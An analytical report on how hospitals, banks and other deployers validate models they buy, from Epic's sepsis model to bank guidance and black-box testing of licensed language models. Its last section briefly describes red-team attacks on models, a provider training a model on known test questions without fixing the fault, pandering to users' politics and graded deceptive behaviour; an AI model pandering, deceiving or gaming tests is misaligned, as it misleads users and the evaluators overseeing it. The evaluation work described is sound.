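In 2005 GM needed someone who knew both that the key slipped and that the airbags depended on the key's position. That person might have persuaded GM to issue a recall instead of arguing about cost, nine years earlier than it did and before most of the affected cars had been on the road for long. Knowing more about switches would have helped GM less, since DeGiorgio had the torque measurement and approved the part anyway.

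The distinction between component and architectural knowledge only partly explains the GM case. GM's investigators also lacked two facts about the component itself, that the original switch was below specification and that a later one was different. Both facts were known within GM but hadn't reached the investigators. A procedure could have helped more than expertise. WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain* reports that after the recall, GM stopped letting any one person order changes to a part.

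A deployer could make GM's mistake even if its provider were completely open. Suppose the insurer's vendor discloses that the assistant treats a policy as valid whenever the policy database doesn't respond. The manager who approves the assistant reads this and considers it a minor inconvenience. The database team, which has never seen the vendor's document, takes the database offline every Sunday night for maintenance.

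## Hospitals that buy clinical prediction models and language models

Recalls and lawsuits exposed the faults at Takata and GM, but these cases can't show how often buyers check parts that are never in the news. There are figures for American hospitals, which report in national surveys whether they test the prediction models they use, and several university hospitals have published tests of models they bought. Most of these models come from the company that supplies the hospital's electronic health records, often the market leader, Epic Systems.

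### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that turned a patient's data into a risk score between 0 and 100. Hundreds of hospitals used it to alert staff to patients who might be developing sepsis.

The best-known test of Epic's sepsis model came from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83,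 but Wong's team found 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Several teams that tested the Epic sepsis model elsewhere also found it inaccurate, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), who evaluated it in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results varied widely between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

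A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), suggests some reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's. Epic had compared the model's scores with labels that were not based on clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can get a good AUROC by raising the score after the doctor has acted, when an alert is of little use.

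To find out that the model performed badly, the Michigan researchers needed its scores, the hospital's records and people who could analyse them, but they did not need to know how the model worked. They had an advantage over the carmakers that bought Takata's inflators, because a hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, while the propellant took years to degrade. For a model like this, a deployer can make up for much of its missing component knowledge by local validation, which means testing the model on the deployer's own data and in the conditions where it will be used.

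A hospital could change the score that triggered an alert, but only Epic could rebuild the model. Epic released a new version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### The second version

Epic addressed the problems that researchers had criticised and replaced the original formula with a model built from many small decision trees. It also let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested the new model at four health systems that had made this adjustment. To compare the systems fairly, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it scored.

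| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old one's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, were close to the researchers' results. Epic's staff had given the researchers these figures in a video meeting.

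But a hospital that knew only the AUROC would have had little idea what to expect on its wards. Even at MetroHealth, where the model ranked patients best, four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis. The reason is that sepsis is rare. If s is the share of sepsis cases the model catches, c the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and p the share of patients who have sepsis, then the share of flagged patients who really have it is

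sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

At MetroHealth, sensitivity (s) was 0.60, specificity (c) was 0.96 and sepsis prevalence (p) was 0.018, so about one in five alerts was correct. Oregon's model had a lower AUROC, but its alerts were more often correct because more of its patients had sepsis. The vendor can't give one figure for all hospitals because it depends on each hospital's patients.

Michigan and Emory also used different thresholds, 14 and 37 respectively. The model missed 40% of cases at Michigan's threshold and would have missed more at Emory's. The 60% that it caught excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total.

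Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally, and their results support this. But their own test has weaknesses. They identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. The alerts were live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that were then used to confirm it. The share of patients with sepsis did not rise after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

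Outsiders published the first multicentre test of the new version almost four years after its release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

### How many hospitals test their models

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their health-record vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

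Later figures are somewhat better. The first row below shows the use of predictive AI, from the federal health technology office (ASTP 2025). The testing rates come from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and cover hospitals that used machine learning.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive AI in the health record | 66% | 71% |
| Tested for accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
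| Tested for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitored models after introducing them | – | 58.1% |

These rates count hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so some of the others tested a few. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals in the survey for 2025 used predictive AI of any kind, but only 57% had it in the health record. The apparent fall from 71% to 57% probably reflects a change in the questions, since the new survey covered AI outside the record separately.

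In these surveys, a hospital that studied 38,455 stays and one that glanced at last month's alerts can both answer "yes." Respondents also report on their own hospitals, and few people like to admit that they don't check a tool they use on patients. So the share of hospitals that could have caught a fault like the one at Michigan is probably well below 70%. Another warning sign is that three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Those groups may review a tool thoroughly from several angles, or they may work like GM's committee, where nobody asked the crucial question.

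Hospitals were also less likely to test billing and outpatient follow-up models than clinical care models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong warned that administrative tools can create barriers to care too. For example, a scheduling model that predicts missed appointments might double-book the patients who find it hardest to travel.

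### Why some hospitals test more than others

Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system, or developed their own models. The last result resembles the pattern among carmakers, where engineers who had designed parts were better at judging them. But it doesn't prove that building models teaches a hospital to test them, because a hospital that can afford data scientists can do both. After adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models in 2025.

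Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely, a problem that money can't easily solve. Michigan had 1,345 visits with sepsis, enough to estimate the share that the model caught to within about 3 percentage points. A hospital with 50 cases that found the same 60% would know only that the true share was probably between 46% and 74%. It might notice a model that performed as poorly as Epic's first one did at Michigan, but not one that had slowly become somewhat worse. About half of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds.

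Bias is even harder to test than accuracy, because the hospital has to divide its cases into groups. Even Michigan had only 32 visits by Asian patients with sepsis, so an estimate for that group would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. This may be one reason fewer hospitals test for bias than for accuracy. Members of a health system can pool their patients, as the carmakers pooled their Takata inflators, and share the cost of the analysts. The four-site sepsis study had 16 authors, and most small hospitals could not spare that many people to study one alert.

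### Scribes, messages and summaries

Hospitals have adopted generative AI, most of it based on language models, much faster than they adopted predictive models. Richwine and colleagues reported that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, compared with 32% a year earlier. Part of the increase may come from counting tools outside the health record, since 61% had generative AI inside it. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, is the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. Hospitals also use AI to draft messages to patients (42%), write discharge summaries (34%) and summarise charts for nursing handovers (33%). More than half use AI to support clinical decisions, though that includes predictive models.

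Only 29% of hospitals with generative AI said they had developed any of it themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues think that "self-developed" AI mostly means a commercial model that the hospital has modified, for example by writing its own prompts. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% got some of it from companies other than their record vendor. But 77% of the hospitals that use it to draft messages rely only on the record vendor for that task. That vendor may license the language model from another company, as the insurer's vendor does.

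The national testing rates don't cover these tools. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the 2024 survey asked what proportion of a hospital's *predictive* AI it had tested on local data. There is reason to expect hospitals to test language models less, because the method that worked at Michigan doesn't work for them. A sepsis score can be compared with the health record, which later shows whether the patient developed sepsis. No record contains the correct version of a clinical note, so somebody has to listen to the consultation and decide whether the scribe left out an allergy, invented a symptom or just phrased something oddly.

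If a clinician needs ten minutes to check an AI scribe's note against the recording, checking 300 notes would take 50 hours. Even if the clinician found no serious errors, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten seriously wrong notes a day at a hospital with 1,000 daily consultations. Comparing two versions of the scribe would take nearly 800 hours, because the hospital would need about 2,300 notes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2%.

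Counting how often clinicians edit the drafts would be much easier, since the software can do it automatically. But a clinician may leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because they didn't read it closely, and the count would be the same in both cases. The clinician who signs the note is supposed to catch its mistakes, but how reliably they do so is uncertain, as it is with the insurer's adjuster. A hospital could measure this by planting known errors in practice notes and counting how many get through.

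Small rural hospitals may be the most exposed. Critical access hospitals, which are mostly small and remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but Richwine and colleagues found no such gap for generative AI. The difference between these results is uncertain, but if it is real, language models have spread to hospitals that had little practice testing simpler models.

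### The label that vendors had to provide

A federal rule briefly gave hospitals some of the component knowledge they could not produce themselves. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), called ASTP for a while, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Vendors take part voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and ASTP/ONC (2025) reported that 96% of hospitals had it in 2021.

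In late 2023 the office finalised the HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, vendors of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied with it. These included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, its training data, its known risks, its validation results, and how the vendor would maintain it. Vendors also had to manage each tool's risks. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

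The office soon changed its mind. In December 2025 it proposed another rule, HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, along with the AI label. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office's reason for removing the label was that it had not been shown to be clinically useful. The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removed the label. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Vendors will then no longer have to supply the source attributes or, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, keep reviewing their risk management.

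Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on a health technology blog, summarises the dispute. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the label while treating patients, that compliance work discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the label was meant mainly for the hospital staff who choose, approve and monitor software.

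The objectors are more convincing than the office about readers. Drivers never read Takata's test reports either, but carmakers used them to decide what to buy. The FDA's review of medical devices is also only a partial substitute, because it excludes many decision-support tools inside health records. The office's point about cost is harder to assess, because its estimate of $1.55 billion in savings is for the whole rule, including all the other criteria it removed or revised.

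### Whether the label helped hospitals without specialists

Testing rates rose between 2023 and 2024, before vendors had to provide the label, so the label is very unlikely to have caused the increase. Epic's first sepsis model is a better test of what the label could tell a hospital. An experienced reader who saw how Epic had trained and validated the model might have asked about the antibiotic orders, but an inexperienced one would probably have seen the accuracy figure of 0.76 to 0.83 and been reassured. This closely fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs prior knowledge to absorb new knowledge.

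A label also could not have contained the figures that varied most between the four sites, such as the right threshold and the share of false alerts. Hospitals could use the label's 31 items to decide what to test, but those without analysts had nobody to run the tests. The labelling duty also covered only part of the market, since it applied to predictive tools that vendors supplied with certified software, and many scribes come from other companies.

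So the label probably did little for the hospitals that most needed help, which is a reason to supplement it rather than remove it. Nong and colleagues recommended technical support, testing tools and training. In June 2026 the health sector was asking the government for help with evaluating AI, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). A shared testing service could have read the labels for many small hospitals.

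Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 items in their contracts and again with every update. A large health system may get them, but an independent rural hospital has about as much bargaining power over its record vendor as the insurer has over its model provider.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, shows what a buyer with more power can learn. In a pilot called WISeR, six companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six within three months, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit and that Nonalgorithmic summarises. The complaints included late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. The companies earn part of their pay from the savings on denied treatments.

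In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The gap may reflect caution rather than error, because a cautious system would send every doubtful case to a person. Medicare could see the pattern only because someone recorded both the AI's answer and the reviewer's. The figures also leave out the AI's mistaken approvals, which a buyer would find only by having clinicians review a sample of the requests it approved.

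## Banks that must validate the models they buy

American hospitals largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to test a model they buy, but bank supervisors have expected more of banks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to validate all their models, including the ones they bought. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known as SR 11-7, applied until April 2026, when the agencies replaced it with a text that does not cover generative AI.

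### Effective challenge

SR 11-7 covered any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be expert opinions, but the output had to be a number, such as a credit score. A model that writes summaries arguably fell outside this definition, although the agencies wanted banks to control such tools rigorously too.

The agencies generally expected a model to be validated by people who had neither built nor used it and had no stake in the result. Their guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. Those people need incentives, competence and influence. The Delphi engineer who reported the weak ignition switch to GM was competent but lacked the influence to get it changed.

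In a full validation, the bank evaluated the model's conceptual soundness (its design, assumptions and data), monitored the model in use, and compared its output with what happened. The bank also had to review each model at least once a year.

The agencies accepted that vendors might keep their code secret, but they expected banks to apply the same principles to bought models. The vendor was to provide test results, known limitations and evidence of how it had developed the model. The bank had to find out what data the vendor had used and how well they represented its own situation. Boeing had not documented either when it relied on GS Yuasa's industrial battery cells. The agencies also told banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case the vendor went out of business or either side ended the contract.

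### A bought credit model, step by step

Suppose a bank buys a model that estimates how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default within a year. The bank's validator, who had no part in choosing the model, first checks whether the vendor designed it for the kind of loan the bank offers.

The validator next reviews the model's design. The vendor won't release its code or training data, but its documentation lists the variables, explains why each should predict default, and describes the borrowers whose loans the vendor used to build the model. If most of those borrowers had steady salaries and the bank lends mainly to seasonal farm workers, the validator has found a possible weakness before running any tests. The validator can also build a rough substitute from the bank's past loans and check whether the same variables predict default.

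The validator can also test the model without seeing inside it. In sensitivity analysis, the validator changes an input and checks whether the output moves as expected. For example, adding to an applicant's debts should not normally lower the estimated risk. In benchmarking, the validator scores the same applicants with another model, such as a credit bureau's, and investigates large differences.

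Comparing predictions with outcomes takes a year. Say the bank makes n = 5,000 loans with an average predicted default probability of p = 2%. If the model is right and borrowers default independently, then 95% of the time the number of defaults should be within

np ± 1.96√(np(1 − p)) ≈ 100 ± 19

So 140 defaults would be good evidence that the model underestimates risk. The real range is somewhat wider, because a bad harvest would affect many borrowers at once. The bank also learns nothing about the applicants it refused, some of whom would have repaid.

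Until those results arrive, the bank can limit lending that relies on the score and let loan officers overrule the model. Under SR 11-7, the bank should analyse these overrides. If they are frequent or consistently improve on the model's results, the model probably needs revision.

### The same steps for a language model

Suppose the bank licenses a language model to summarise customer complaints for the staff who decide which are urgent. The bank receives 20,000 complaints a year, 5% of which allege discrimination.

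The validator can still define the model's purpose, for example by allowing staff to use its summaries to sort complaints but not to decide compensation. The validator mostly can't check the design, because a language model has no short list of variables with a reason for each. If the provider describes its training data only in general terms, the validator can't tell how well the data represent the bank's customers. The bank also can't build even a rough substitute for a foundation model from its own files.

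Sensitivity analysis still works to some extent. The validator can change only the customer's name, or introduce spelling mistakes, and see whether the summary makes the complaint sound less serious. But somebody has to judge each pair of summaries. The model may also summarise the same complaint differently each time, so the validator needs repeated runs to tell whether the change caused the difference. Benchmarking against a second language model takes little work, but both models may leave out the same details. The 2011 guidance warned that a close match could give a bank a "false degree of comfort".

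As with hospitals' AI scribes, no record shows whether a summary was right, so the bank has to decide in advance what counts as an error. For example, it could count a summary as wrong if it omits an allegation of discrimination. A random sample of 400 complaints would contain about 20 such allegations. Even if the summaries included all 20, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model omits no more than 14% of all such allegations, or 140 a year. If the validator instead tested the model on 300 old complaints that staff had recorded as alleging discrimination, and the summaries included every allegation, that limit would fall to about 1%, or 10 a year. To design this test, the validator has to know which complaints matter most, but not how the model works.

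Limits on use work about as well as they do for the credit model. The bank can require staff to read the original complaint before they reply, and it can keep the summaries out of its reports to regulators. Monitoring also works if staff regularly compare a sample of summaries with the originals. But the bank shouldn't wait for users to object, because users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, as the agencies noted in 2011. A complaints department, for example, may look better if the summaries leave out the worst allegations.

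### What replaced the guidance

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the new text.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on theory that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods |
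| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Bought models | The vendor should provide evidence of development, test results and limitations | The bank should understand the design, data and performance, but may not get the code, data or methodology |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
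| If a bank does not comply | Not mentioned | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The new text keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. The agencies now also accept that, for some models, benchmarking or measures of interpretability may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. That would have helped with language models, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions themselves) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. The guidance therefore applies to the credit model but not to the complaint summariser, which the bank is far less equipped to check.

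The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which creates no new requirements and mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. It suggests that banks classify a system by the consequences of failure and by how much it does without human oversight. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. According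 to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model validation may still be useful, but banks may adapt them for systems whose output varies or that suppliers update continuously.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have taken a similar approach. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect a bank's AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

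In the UK, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) covers all types of model that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology", whether a bank built or bought them. It has been in force since May 2024 and applies only to banks and investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Other banks may follow it voluntarily, but it does not cover insurers.

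### Can banks meet the standard?

The case against the standard is that a bank can't judge whether a design is sound if it isn't allowed to see it. RiskSpan, which validates models for banks, reports in *Validating Vendor Models* that its staff often can't interview the developer or review the code, and that they may get poor documentation, no development data and little explanation of what the custom settings do. RiskSpan earns money from this work, so it has some reason to stress how hard it is, but the agencies anticipated most of these problems in 2011.

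The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, made banks responsible for validating the models they bought, and its definition of a model was not limited to financial models. The cybersecurity company Proofpoint nevertheless argued in *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products* that the guidance did not apply to its products because the company doesn't build financial models.

In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a US lobby group, asked the federal government to clarify how its guidance on models and suppliers applied to AI and to make that guidance more proportionate to risk. The CBA (2025) also wanted federal agencies to close gaps in their staff's knowledge of AI. That request was partly self-serving, since the association expected better-informed examiners to worry less, but examiners do need to be able to judge a model in order to judge a bank's validation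 of it.

According to Deloitte's *From principle to practice*, the British regulator responded to banks' concerns about secrecy in its final policy by accepting that vendors' documents would not disclose proprietary information, but it still expected banks to get enough information to validate their own use of the model. This is reasonable for the credit model, because a vendor can describe the borrowers in the model's data without revealing its formula. It is less helpful for the complaint summariser, because nobody knows which facts about the training data would predict that the summariser will leave out an allegation. The American agencies took much the same position on ordinary bought models but exempted generative AI from the standard.

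### Competence or paperwork

There is less public evidence about how well banks validate models than about how often hospitals test them, because hospitals answer national surveys, whereas the results of bank examinations are generally confidential. The CBA even asked for permission to share supervisory information with suppliers when a bank needs their help to answer an examiner. Examiners have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters story summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), but this doesn't show how good the banks' answers are.

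In their 2011 guidance, the agencies suggested judging whether a bank's validators are effective by looking for actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of their findings. If a bank has validated 200 models and never changed, restricted or rejected any of them, its validation is probably a formality. Validators of a licensed language model can still pass this test if their findings lead the bank to rewrite the prompt, restrict the model's use or cancel the licence.

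Whether a duty to validate creates competence probably depends on what it makes people do. Staff learn how a model behaves when they have to choose test cases, read the summaries and explain the failures, much as Fiat's engineers learned about components by developing them. They learn very little from obtaining a document from the vendor and filing it. For language models, collecting vendor documents no longer makes sense, but testing is still possible. The American agencies excluded generative AI from the whole text, although they could have dropped only the examination of the design and kept the duty to test results, limit use and monitor.

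Under SR 26-2, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. But these tools are harder to use when a bank's validation looks weak, though nothing has gone wrong yet. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

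A bank can also pay someone else to validate a model. The agencies allowed this in 2011, provided that someone inside the bank could understand and evaluate the work. A bank without such a person has to rely on one supplier's knowledge to judge another supplier's model.

### Small banks and suppliers they cannot replace

Testing costs a small bank more in proportion to its size. The number of complaints a validator has to check depends on the error rate the bank wants to rule out, and hardly at all on its number of customers. A bank that receives 2,000 complaints a year, including 100 that allege discrimination, would need three years of files to collect the 300 discrimination complaints in the example. In 2011 the agencies thought small banks might not need their own model developers if they chose suitable models. The OCC told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models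 every year, and SR 26-2 now generally excludes banks with $30 billion in assets or less. These exemptions save small banks money, but their customers are no better protected from a bad model than a large bank's customers are.

Small banks also have little power to make vendors disclose anything. Many rely on a core provider, a company that runs the software for their accounts and transactions. In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed closer supervision of these companies. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' view that core providers sometimes disclose little to banks and can disrupt their checks. *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the underlying problem as dependency, because a small bank can't bargain with a company it can't leave.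 A supervisor can ask such a company questions that its small customers couldn't get answered. The same approach could help with AI providers, which have even more customers and disclose little.

On the same day, the regulators proposed guidance on suppliers in general that would demand less of banks. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace guidance from 2023, under which banks should oversee suppliers that support "critical activities" more rigorously. Banks would instead concentrate on relationships whose disruption could cause material financial harm or a non-trivial violation of law. They could accept a supplier that refuses site visits or withholds information if they decided that other factors made up for it. Examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment", but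 the bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities.

The proposal would also let banks check suppliers together, which might help small banks more than any exemption would. Banks that license the same language model could then share validators and test cases, like hospitals in a health system. The regulators have extended the comment deadline to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Like SR 26-2, the final guidance would not be binding.

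## Testing a licensed model from outside

A firm that uses a model through an API can usually do only black-box testing, which means judging the model by its outputs without seeing its weights, training data or internal workings. A bank's validator who tests a complaint summariser, for example, sees only the complaints that go in and the summaries that come out. The hospital analysts who tested Epic's sepsis model worked in much the same way.

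### What access to the inside adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four kinds of access.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
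| White-box | Weights, internal activations and the ability to train the model further | Attacks calculated from the weights, study of the model's internal workings, searches for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, methods, documents and the provider's own test results | Checks on the data and methods, tests aimed at likely faults |

A model has so many possible inputs that a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter. The tester also can't study the parts of a system separately. If the claims assistant refuses to discuss mould, the insurer can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter the provider put in front of it. And a provider that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

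Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect cases in which the model did or did not pander, while a white-box tester can check whether the model's internal activations contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding no trace would be much stronger evidence that the model won't pander. Documents and help from the provider's staff can also help a firm choose what to test. For example, an insurer that learns the model was trained mostly on American policies would know to test it on British ones.

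*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which lets the tester see the answers the system would actually give and use the same test on any model. This suits deployers fairly well. An insurer, for example, can test the model together with its own prompt and policy database, which a study of the weights alone would leave out. Black-box testers can also use methods developed by people with more access. Casper and colleagues note that researchers first worked out several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models.

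White-box access does not guarantee an explanation either. Providers themselves have found unwanted behaviour in their models whose cause they could not fully trace.

### How many conversations a deployer needs

Suppose the insurer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its assistant gives a harmful answer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. A harmful answer might be telling a customer with a flooded kitchen that it is safe to switch the power back on. By the rule of three, the insurer needs about 3,000 realistic conversations with no harmful answers.

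The insurer needs about 4,700 conversations if it wants to allow for one harmful answer in the test, and about 6,300 to allow for two. It has to choose the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding conversations until the result looks good will approve unsafe models more than 5% of the time.

Good models can also fail the test. An assistant that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations is ten times safer than the insurer requires, but would still fail about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to give a harmful answer only about once in 58,000 conversations.

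Someone has to read the answers, which takes 250 hours for 3,000 conversations at five minutes each. Another model can do most of the reading, but if it detects only 80% of harmful answers, the insurer needs about 3,750 conversations to support the same claim. To measure the detection rate, staff have to test the grading model on answers they already know are harmful.

Even a perfect result leaves out a good deal:

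- A rate just under 1 in 1,000 could still mean nearly 100 harmful answers a year for an insurer with 100,000 claims.
- The limit is an average. A group of customers who make 1 in 2,000 claims could get a harmful answer every time, and the assistant would still meet the requirement.
- A winter of burst pipes would bring questions that a summer sample lacks.
- Customers who want to cheat the insurer don't send random messages. They look for one that works and use it again.
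- The result applies only to the version of the model that the insurer tested.

The conversations also have to be independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and have a model produce variations on each. If m is the number of variations per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, then n conversations are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 scenarios, 30 variations of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 conversations are worth about 194. A perfect result would then show only that the harmful rate is below about 1.5%.

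As with Takata's inflators, a tester who knows where failures are likely needs far fewer tests. Suppose harmful answers occur only when customers ask about electricity, gas or injuries, and these topics make up 2% of conversations. If 300 such conversations produce no harmful answer, the rate for these topics is below 1%, so the overall rate is below 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. That is a stronger result from a tenth of the work. But it depends entirely on the assumption that the other 98% of conversations produce no harmful answers, and a deployer that knows little about how models fail has little basis for making it.

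### Replaying real conversations

The insurer's best source of realistic conversations is its own records. OpenAI has used its own records to test models on a much larger scale. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the results with how the newer model behaved once it was in use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

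When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. The figure was 92% for the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests also covered. Those tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, were right only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

The method was worse at predicting how often misbehaviour would occur. Its estimates were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, but the worst was too low by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate than a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates.

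The study also helps show which kind of access matters most. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with older public ones, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they also hid the model's written reasoning from the grader, the error for deceptive and similar behaviour grew from 2.5 to 3.1, which could easily be chance. Realistic conversations may therefore matter more than seeing the model's reasoning for estimating how often a known fault occurs. That would help deployers, who have records of their own customers' conversations but often can't see the reasoning.

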